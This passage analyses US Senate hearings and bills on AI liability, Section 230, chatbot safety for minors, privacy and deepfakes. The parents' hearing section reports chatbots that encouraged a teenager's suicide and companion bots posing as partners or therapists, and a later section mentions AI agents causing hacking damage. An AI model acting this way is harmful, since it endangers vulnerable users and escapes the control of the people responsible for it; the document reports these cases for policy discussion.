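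Marcus told Graham that reproducing content is fundamentally different from generating it. He wanted companies to be liable for harm, but thought existing law had gaps and lawsuits would be too slow for many of the dangers. Montgomery said IBM supported making liability depend on reasonable care, a form of the fault standard. None of the three argued that AI companies should be immune. Two days later, the Supreme Court decided *Gonzalez* without ruling on Section 230, leaving the matter to Congress and the lower courts.

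Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act on 14 June 2023. It would have removed an online service's Section 230 immunity from any civil claim or criminal charge where the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by that service. It would have kept the protection for removing objectionable material in good faith. The bill would not have created a new right to sue, so plaintiffs would still have needed a claim under another law.

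Critics thought the word "involves" was too broad. For example, a user might write a false accusation against a neighbour and ask a social network's built-in AI tool to correct the spelling before posting it. Under the test Bennett described, the network would normally keep its immunity, because it contributed nothing to what made the post unlawful. The bill could remove that immunity because AI corrected the spelling.

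One reply is Franks's point that losing immunity does not make a company liable. The neighbour would still have to prove every part of a libel claim against the network. That helps a large company somewhat, but a small one would have to pay for a defence that Section 230 now makes unnecessary. Limiting the bill to harmful material that the AI itself contributed would have answered most of the objection. In December 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Cruz objected.

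The September framework covered more than the June bill. According to the copy from Senator Blumenthal's office, it proposed that AI companies face enforcement by the oversight body and lawsuits by injured people (private rights of action) when their systems breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other legally recognised harm. It also called on Congress to clarify that Section 230 "does not apply to A.I." Read literally, that wording is much broader than the June bill and could remove immunity from most social media feeds, because platforms already use machine learning to choose what people see, as Schnapper had pointed out in March.

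Farid, Altman and Marcus all spoke before the framework and the June bill, so the clause passes the timing test for influence, but it does poorly on the other two. Denying Section 230 protection to AI is a distinctive idea, but Justice Neil Gorsuch had suggested during the *Gonzalez* argument in February that the law would not protect AI-generated content. Senator Ron Wyden and former congressman Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, said in March that it did not cover such content. Hawley himself is an even closer source for the right to sue. He had filed a brief in *Gonzalez* and argued in March for giving victims their day in court.

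### The parents' hearing

By September 2025, senators had actual cases to consider. At a Judiciary subcommittee hearing chaired by Hawley on 16 September, three parents described what had happened to their children.

Matthew Raine's son Adam died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Raine said the chatbot went from helping with homework to acting as a "suicide coach". He said it mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. Megan Garcia's son Sewell died at 14 after long involvement with a companion on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. She said the companion posed as a romantic partner and a therapist, and never told him that it was not human or that he should talk to a person. "Jane Doe" said her teenage son, who has autism, began harming himself after using the same service. When she sued, the company argued that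 he had accepted terms limiting its liability to $100.

The families' evidence is detailed because they had chat records, but they were also suing the companies, and courts had not decided the cases they described. Their evidence can show that a chatbot is capable of such conversations, but not how often they occur or how much they contributed to a death.

Prinstein, of the American Psychological Association, and Torney, of Common Sense Media, gave more general evidence. Prinstein said that adolescents are especially sensitive to social approval and that a chatbot that always agrees may keep them from learning to handle real relationships. He wanted a ban on chatbots that pose as psychologists or other licensed professionals. Much of the research he relied on was about adolescents and social media, because chatbots were too new for long-term studies.

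Torney's organisation had tested chatbots using accounts set up as teenagers' and found that the chatbots would discuss self-harm and other dangerous behaviour. Its survey found that 72 per cent of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. Senator Peter Welch, who later backed a chatbot bill, says in the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* that nearly three-quarters of young people "are now turning to" unregulated chatbots. If he took the number from the survey, his wording made occasional use sound more like a habit.

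In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims in Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI proceed, including claims that the app was defectively designed. The company had sought dismissal on free speech grounds without relying on Section 230. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on whether a chatbot is a product.

### The AI LEAD and GUARD Acts

Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act thirteen days after the hearing. The bill, *S. 2937* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would treat AI systems as products, settling the question left open in Garcia's case. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) compares a harmful AI system to a defective toy car that injures a child, whose parents can sue the maker.

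A developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable care in design, failing to give adequate warnings, or breaking an express promise about the product. It would also be liable if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous, a standard closer to strict liability. A business that deploys someone else's system could also be liable, for example if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. The parents in the diet example could therefore sue under federal law whether or not their state treats software as a product.

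The GUARD Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced with other senators on 28 October, would ban AI companions for minors and create new crimes for companies whose chatbots solicit or produce sexual content with them (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025). Under the bill's text, *S. 3062* (U.S. Senate, 2025), chatbot companies would have to verify users' ages by more than a typed date of birth. A chatbot would have to disclose that it is not human at the start of a conversation and every 30 minutes after that, and could not claim to be a licensed professional.

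| Bill | Introduced | Who could bring a case | Is fault required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | 14 June 2023 | Anyone with a claim under another law | Depends on the other law |
| AI LEAD Act | 29 September 2025 | Injured people, the US attorney general and state attorneys general | Yes for careless design, with a separate ground for unreasonably dangerous products |
| GUARD Act | 28 October 2025 | The US attorney general and state attorneys general | For the new crimes, a company must act knowingly or recklessly |

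Both 2025 bills came after the parents' testimony, but the AI LEAD Act followed so quickly that its sponsors had probably started drafting it before the hearing. The part of the act closest to the testimony covers "unconscionable" limits on liability and would stop companies from using contract terms like the $100 cap that Jane Doe described. Her account may have helped the case for this fairly unusual provision, but her lawsuit was already public, and consumer lawyers have fought such terms for years.

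The GUARD Act is closer to what witnesses asked for. Its disclosure rule would address Garcia's complaint, its rule on licensed professionals matches Prinstein's request, and Common Sense Media had recommended that nobody under 18 use AI companions. Parents also attended the senators' press conference. But New York and California had already passed laws requiring companion chatbots to remind users that they are not human, and Russell had asked for a general right to know in July 2023. The hearing probably did more to build support for these measures than to originate them.

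The libertarian magazine Reason argued in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) that Hawley's liability and testing bills would set back American AI and the economy. The GUARD Act's age checks would require adults to give up some privacy too, and an injured family could not sue under it. Neither the AI LEAD Act nor the GUARD Act appears to have become law by October 2026. The Senate sent the AI LEAD Act to the Judiciary Committee, while the GUARD Act gained more cosponsors.

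### Section 230 at thirty

On 18 March 2026, the Commerce Committee held a hearing to mark thirty years of Section 230. Few senators wanted to repeal it. Cruz, who had once called for repeal, now feared that it would lead platforms to censor more. According to Lima-Strong's transcript, all four witnesses accepted that companies can be responsible for some of their design choices, but they disagreed about how far that responsibility extends.

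Daphne Keller, a Stanford scholar and former Google lawyer, thought the courts were already working out which features count as design. Her examples included autoplay, notifications and the infinite scroll that Harris had described in 2019. She opposed removing immunity from recommendation algorithms altogether. Like Farid, she cited the figure that 70 per cent of YouTube views come from recommendations, but she drew the opposite conclusion. With so many views at stake, she argued, YouTube without immunity would have a strong reason to stop recommending anything risky, including accusations against powerful people.

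Matthew Bergman, who represents families suing social media companies, thought waiting for the courts would lead to more children's deaths. He accepted that Section 230 should protect a platform that moderates badly, but opposed protecting one that tries to keep children online by sending them harmful material they never looked for. Nadine Farid Johnson, of the Knight First Amendment Institute, suggested instead that platforms should keep their immunity only if they met standards for privacy, transparency and users' ability to move their data and contacts elsewhere.

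Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, gave the fullest argument about AI. He said the output is the company's own product because, although a user provides the prompt, the company designs the model, chooses the training data and sets the terms on which it runs. He thought this was obvious from the statute but wanted Congress to say so before a lower court decided otherwise. He also opposed blocking state AI laws without passing a serious federal one, because he thought that would repeat the mistake of protecting an industry before anyone understood it.

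### Who pays for what an agent does?

AI agents make liability harder to assign because they can cause damage without producing any harmful text for a person to read. After the Hugging Face break-in, Hawley held a hearing of his Homeland Security subcommittee on 30 September 2026, partly to ask who should pay. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told senators that state negligence and product liability law might already apply, along with rules against unfair business practices. Criminal law fits less well because it often requires proof of intent and was written with human offenders in mind, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

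Ohm urged Congress to consider strict liability when an AI agent causes physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). A company would not automatically pay for every bad answer, and the family in the diet example could benefit only if the rule also covered chatbots. *Mackenzie Arnold statement*, submitted earlier to Schumer's Insight Forums, had proposed a narrower version of strict liability, for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

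Hawley described the principle to the hearing as "if you break it, you pay for it", which sounds like strict liability, but his own bill is more cautious. He announced the bill the day before Ohm testified, so the testimony cannot explain the original plan. Edward Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced it.

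The AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. A developer with reasonable safeguards could therefore escape liability under the bill even if its agent shut down a hospital, whereas under Ohm's proposal it could still have to pay.

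## Privacy and deepfakes

The Commerce Committee was hearing about personal data well before senators worried about chatbots or agents, and often from the same people. Espinel and Hartzog each returned after several years. Espinel had changed position, at least on the need for legislation, while Hartzog's views were nearly the same.

### From voluntary practice to legal duties

In written testimony for the December 2017 hearing *Digital Decision-Making*, Espinel (2017) asked Congress to open up government data, keep data moving freely across borders, and pay for research and training. She accepted that companies would need to explain how their AI systems work, but proposed no law requiring it. The House had already passed the open-data bill she wanted, and it became law in January 2019.

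Two other witnesses that day did not want new AI rules either. Felten (2017), a Princeton computer scientist, thought existing regulators could adapt, as aviation officials were doing for drones. Castro (2017), from a think tank that promotes innovation, wanted government to deal with harms as they arose instead of making developers prove safety first. Both doubted that forcing companies to reveal their algorithms would achieve much. Felten pointed out that code may contain trade secrets, and that even a system's designers cannot foresee everything it will do.

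As an alternative, Felten wanted developers to state which safety and fairness properties a system has, and under what conditions, and to support those claims with tests and monitoring. Castro relied more on competition. He argued that if one lender's algorithm turned away creditworthy minority applicants, a rival could profit by lending to them. But Felten noted that a system trained on biased decisions will probably repeat them, and rival lenders may well have similar records.

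By February 2019, Espinel wanted a national privacy law that would replace the states' own. She told the Senate Commerce Committee that people should be able to see, correct and delete the data companies hold about them. Companies would need explicit consent to use sensitive data, such as health records, and the law would let the FTC fine them for a first offence. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation had taken effect nine months earlier, and California had passed a privacy law that would apply from 2020. Her organisation's members would face legal duties anyway, which probably made a single national law more attractive.

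She also had a commercial reason to favour strict rules on some uses of data, since her members sell software and do not depend on advertising. She wanted a company's duties to depend on whether it decides how to use personal data or only handles the data for a client. Business software companies often only handle data for clients, so this distinction could leave them with lighter duties.

In September 2023 Espinel went further and asked Congress to make companies assess the impact of high-risk AI, such as systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Should Mandate AI Guidelines for Transparency and Labeling, Say Witnesses* (2023) reported that the witnesses wanted the law to require both transparency and risk assessments. In six years Espinel had moved from supporting voluntary practice to supporting legal duties. The duties were still mild, because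 companies would assess their own systems and could release them without anyone's approval.

### Hartzog's case against consent

Most American privacy rules rest on what lawyers call notice and choice. A company publishes a privacy policy, the user clicks "I agree", and the company may then do what the policy describes. In his 2019 testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, Hartzog argued that more notice and choice would not help.

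One of his reasons was that the company designs the choices. He compared this to letting his children choose between the park and the cinema so that they don't ask for the pet shop. Another reason was that nobody has time to make so many decisions. A person who carefully adjusts the settings on Facebook still has to adjust those on the television, the car and the robot vacuum cleaner. He also argued that one person's consent doesn't protect others. For example, when relatives send their DNA to a testing company, they reveal part of his.

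Hartzog wanted companies to have duties that users could not waive. Companies would have to be honest about risks, keep data confidential and secure, and be loyal to the people the data describes by putting their interests ahead of short-term profit. Some practices, such as collecting certain biometric data, might need an outright ban. Loyalty is the hardest of these duties to define. Hartzog would prohibit "unreasonable self-dealing", but a court would have to decide when ordinary selling becomes disloyal.

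He made much the same argument about AI on 12 September 2023, when he told Blumenthal's subcommittee that transparency, bias checks and ethical principles were half measures. He thought they were worth having but left companies free to build harmful systems as long as they followed the right procedure.

The 2023 framework would let injured people sue, as he had recommended in 2019, but it also calls for consumers to have control over how AI systems use their personal data. He had spent much of his 2019 testimony criticising the idea of control. On privacy, the framework therefore looks closer to the traditional approach than to what was distinctive in his advice.

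### Sensitive facts from ordinary data

The Senate Commerce Committee's hearing of 11 July 2024, published as *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant* (2025), raised another problem for which consent works especially badly. Many privacy laws give extra protection to sensitive data, such as medical records, but AI can infer the same facts from data that nobody thought sensitive. For example, a shopper's purchases may reveal that she is pregnant, even if she would never tell the store.

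Calo (2024) gave that example, which comes from 2012 reports about the retailer Target. He also cited a study, co-written by Horvitz, as showing that software could diagnose postpartum depression from parents' Twitter activity with 83 per cent accuracy. The study's title refers to predicting changes in emotion and behaviour, not diagnosing an illness. Calo wanted the law to treat inferring a sensitive fact like collecting it. His argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, since even a poor guess about someone's health can affect the prices or advertisements they see.

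Calo and Kak both wanted data minimisation, a rule that a company may collect and keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. A weather app could use someone's location to show a forecast, but could not keep years of movements in case they became useful for training AI. In testimony written with her colleague Sarah Myers West, Kak cited the case of Amazon, which had stored recordings of children's voices. The FTC penalised the company and rejected its argument that the recordings would improve its Alexa assistant.

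For Kak, the main advantage was that the rule applies whether or not the user has clicked "I agree". She and Myers West also cited Hartzog's phrase about half measures when they warned that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. Udbhav Tiwari of Mozilla, who opposed restrictive licensing at the same hearing, also supported data minimisation. But he listed informed consent as one way to achieve it, so the witnesses differed on how the rule would work.

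Castro had objected to a similar rule in 2017. Europe's regulation generally lets companies use data only for the purposes they collected it for, and he thought this would keep them from applying AI to data they already had. That is a real drawback, and Kak would have accepted it. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gave a harder example in its account of the 2024 hearing. A self-driving car has to recognise children, so its developer needs pictures of children, even though the law might treat such pictures as especially sensitive. A rule based on necessity could allow this if regulators accepted that the developer needed the pictures.

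### Why privacy bills stalled

In July 2024, the committee discussed the American Privacy Rights Act, which its chair, Senator Maria Cantwell, had drafted with Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers. The bill included data minimisation. Every witness wanted a federal privacy law, though not necessarily this one.

Morgan Reed, who represents small app developers, objected to the bill's exemption for small businesses because it would also have excluded them from preemption, under which federal law overrides state law. A bicycle shop in Nevada with customers in Utah, Arizona and California would still have had to follow each state's rules. Reed thought the bill might even encourage small firms to sell customers' data, because that could bring them under the federal law and free them from the state ones.

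Senator Cruz also wanted a national standard, but said the bill gave the FTC too much power and would help large companies and hurt small ones. He also thought its rules on algorithms would let officials police speech in the name of civil rights. According to the R Street Institute, the updated bill had already dropped its provisions on discrimination and algorithm assessments, so this objection was at least partly out of date. Cruz preferred to give people control of their data and enough information to make choices in the market, an approach close to the notice-and-choice model that Hartzog had called a failure.

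These objections reflected two disputes that the committee had already aired in 2019. The first was whether federal law should override state laws. Senator Roger Wicker, then the chair, wanted it to, while Cantwell refused to let a weaker federal law replace them. Hartzog wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, because states had been first to require companies to report data breaches. The second dispute was whether injured people should be able to sue. Hartzog thought they should, but the retailers' witness, Brian Dodge, wanted only the FTC and state attorneys general to enforce the law.

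As a compromise on both disputes, the 2024 bill would have overridden most state privacy laws but let people sue over many violations, which gave each side a reason to oppose it. A House committee cancelled its vote on the bill two weeks before the Senate hearing, and the bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### Labels and records

Weak privacy law also helps people who make deepfakes. In November 2024, Brookman told the Senate Commerce Committee that scams work better when the scammer knows something about the victim, and that data brokers will sell such details to anyone. He cited research in which AI cut the cost of a personalised scam message from $4.60 to 12 cents. Data minimisation would leave brokers with less to sell but would do little to stop someone from copying a voice or face from a public video.

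Blumenthal had demonstrated the problem in May 2023 by opening the first Oversight of AI hearing with a recording of his cloned voice. The framework called for AI providers to watermark deepfakes or disclose them by other technical means, and for people to be told when they are dealing with an AI system.

A watermark is a hidden pattern that software can detect in an image or sound. A provenance record is attached to a file and shows its origin and edits, with a digital signature that reveals tampering. A phone could sign a photograph when taking it, and an image generator could sign its output as artificial.

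Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights group WITNESS, testified about provenance on 12 September 2023 (WITNESS, *Sam Gregory Testifies at US Senate Subcommittee Hearing on AI*, 2023). He wanted provenance records to show how people and AI had made something, without requiring the maker's name. Someone who films police violence under a dictatorship could be in danger if the video carried their identity. His testimony came too late to explain the framework's watermarking clause. A more likely source is the promise to develop watermarks that seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023.

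Provenance records and watermarks both fail when the person making the fake doesn't cooperate. A screenshot can remove a provenance record, and some open-source generators add no watermark. Mounir Ibrahim, whose company Truepic sells provenance technology, acknowledged to the Senate Commerce Committee that records disappear when files move to services that don't support them. A picture without a record could therefore be real or fake.

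Farid suggested combining the methods. In his written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee in November 2024, he described a standard that attaches a record to a file, hides a watermark in it and takes its digital fingerprint. If someone strips the record, a service can use the fingerprint to identify the file. He doubted the public's ability to spot fakes unaided. In one study, listeners recognised an AI-generated voice as artificial only 60 per cent of the time. He thought labelling would not solve the problem as long as some companies released image generators with no safeguards.

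Brookman supported labels despite their limits, because some people will obey the law. He also wanted to make toolmakers more responsible for misuse. The FTC had once sued QChex, a company that let customers print cheques on any bank account without verifying that they owned it. He thought a company selling voice clones should have similar duties to prevent obvious abuse, while a general tool like ChatGPT should have more leeway because it has many legitimate uses. Companies would have to take only precautions that were worth their cost, a standard short of strict liability.

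### Elections and free speech

In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. David Scanlan, the state's top election official, testified in April about the calls. The other three witnesses ran companies that make or detect synthetic media. Detection can help a broadcaster or an election office check a suspicious recording, but a correction may reach fewer people than the fake did.

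The First Amendment limits penalties for political deepfakes. It strongly protects political speech, including much that is false, and a satirical video may use the same technology as a fraudulent one. Farid acknowledged that it isn't illegal for a politician to lie. He said that new election laws in California and Minnesota would soon face free-speech challenges, but a federal judge had already blocked most of one California law the month before he testified.

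The best reply is a narrower law. Farid treated speech designed to interfere with an election as an exception, and a call that tricks people out of voting is easier to prohibit than an insulting video of a candidate. Prosecutors may still lose, as they did in 2025 when a New Hampshire jury acquitted the consultant behind the Biden calls, whom federal regulators had fined $6 million.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

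Dorota Mani's daughter was 14 when boys at her New Jersey high school used AI to make sexually explicit images of her and other girls. Mani told the Senate Commerce Committee in November 2024 that the school had barely punished the boys and that they still represented it in sports. She said the school kept citing the lack of state and federal laws. She asked senators to pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Cruz had introduced with Senator Amy Klobuchar that summer.

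The Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent. It covers both real images and "digital forgeries", which are fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic images. If a forgery shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended harm or caused it, and that the image was not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor.

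Since 19 May 2026, the act has also required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC enforces these requirements. Brookman had told senators that the agency had 1,292 staff for all its work, down from 1,746 in 1979, so it may struggle to pursue platforms that ignore requests.

The act has other gaps. It does not make it a crime to create a fake and keep it private, and a crude fake may not count as a forgery. A platform has to look for copies only on its own service. Farid had proposed a shared database of known intimate images, like the ones platforms already use for child abuse material, to stop people from re-uploading an image elsewhere.

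Free-speech groups objected most to the 48-hour rule. A platform that has little time to investigate and faces penalties for leaving an image up will tend to remove whatever people complain about, including lawful material. The exception for matters of public concern protects a publisher from prosecution, but it does not appear in the takedown section. Franks's organisation, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, supported creating the new crime but opposed the takedown rule because people could misuse it. Supporters can reply that a request must identify the image and include a signed statement of good faith, and that an image can spread widely in two days. The risk of rapid spread is a good argument for a short deadline, but the supporters' case would be stronger if the act punished false requests.

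The framework had called on Congress to prohibit intimate deepfakes of real people, so this is one of its proposals that became law. Mani's testimony probably mattered more to the bill's passage than to its content. The Commerce Committee had approved the bill in July 2024, four months before she spoke, and Virginia had banned the sharing of such deepfakes in 2019. The Senate passed the bill two weeks after her testimony, but the House did not act before that Congress ended. In 2025 the Senate passed it again without opposition, and the House approved it by 409 votes to 2.

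It also avoided the two disputes that had stalled the privacy bills, because it doesn't override state deepfake laws or let victims sue platforms. It targeted people few senators would defend, and several large technology companies and First Lady Melania Trump supported it.

### Suits by victims and the unfinished bills

Two days after the act was signed, a Judiciary subcommittee heard testimony about what the act had left out. The singer Martina McBride and Mitch Glazier, of the record companies' trade association, wanted people's voices and faces protected in more than sexual images. They supported the NO FAKES Act, as did Suzana Carlos of YouTube. Christen Price, of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, spoke about the victims of sexual deepfakes. Brookman again called for duties on toolmakers. Two months earlier, Consumer Reports had tested six voice-cloning products and found that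 four had no technical safeguard against cloning someone's voice without consent.

Preemption came up here too, as the House was about to pass a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who chaired the hearing, objected that Tennessee needed its own law protecting musicians' voices until Congress passed a federal one. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

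| Act | What it does or would do | Who could bring a case | Last known step by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Punishes publication of intimate images and requires platforms to remove them | Federal prosecutors and the FTC | Law since May 2025 |
| DEFIANCE Act | Lets victims of sexual deepfakes claim damages | The person shown | Passed by the Senate in January 2026 and sent to the House |
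| NO FAKES Act | Gives people a right over digital copies of their voice and likeness | The person copied, or whoever holds the rights | Sent to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2025 |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | Requires consent before AI companies use personal data or copyrighted work | The person whose data or work a company used | Sent to the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2025 |

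Under the DEFIANCE Act, a victim could claim $150,000 from someone who made a sexual deepfake to share it, or who knowingly shared it, and more if the case involved stalking or assault. The Senate has passed the bill twice without opposition, which suggests that senators object less to private lawsuits when the defendants are mostly individuals rather than companies. But a victim has to find out who made the image, and a teenage classmate may be unable to pay.

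The NO FAKES Act would go further, covering companies whose products are mainly designed to make unauthorised copies of people's voices or faces, and platforms that fail to remove such copies after a complaint. It has exceptions for news, documentaries and parody. Critics fear that platforms would remove a parody and leave its maker to argue afterwards that the exception applies. That risk is greater than under the TAKE IT DOWN Act because voices and faces appear in far more lawful speech than intimate images do.

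Hawley and Blumenthal's AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act would let people sue a company that trained AI on their data or copyrighted work without their express consent. It would also require companies to name any third parties that would receive the data. The bill would give people the control promised in the framework, but it would leave them with many of the decisions that Hartzog thought they could not manage. Five days before introducing the bill, Hawley held a hearing on AI companies' use of copyrighted books, which is a closer source for the bill than the privacy testimony.

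Developers would have trouble complying because they can't ask permission from everyone who has written something on the public web. Farid quoted OpenAI's admission that training leading models without copyrighted material would be "impossible", though he had little sympathy for a company then worth $150 billion. None of the three unfinished bills is known to have become law by December 2026. Any that haven't passed both chambers when this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.
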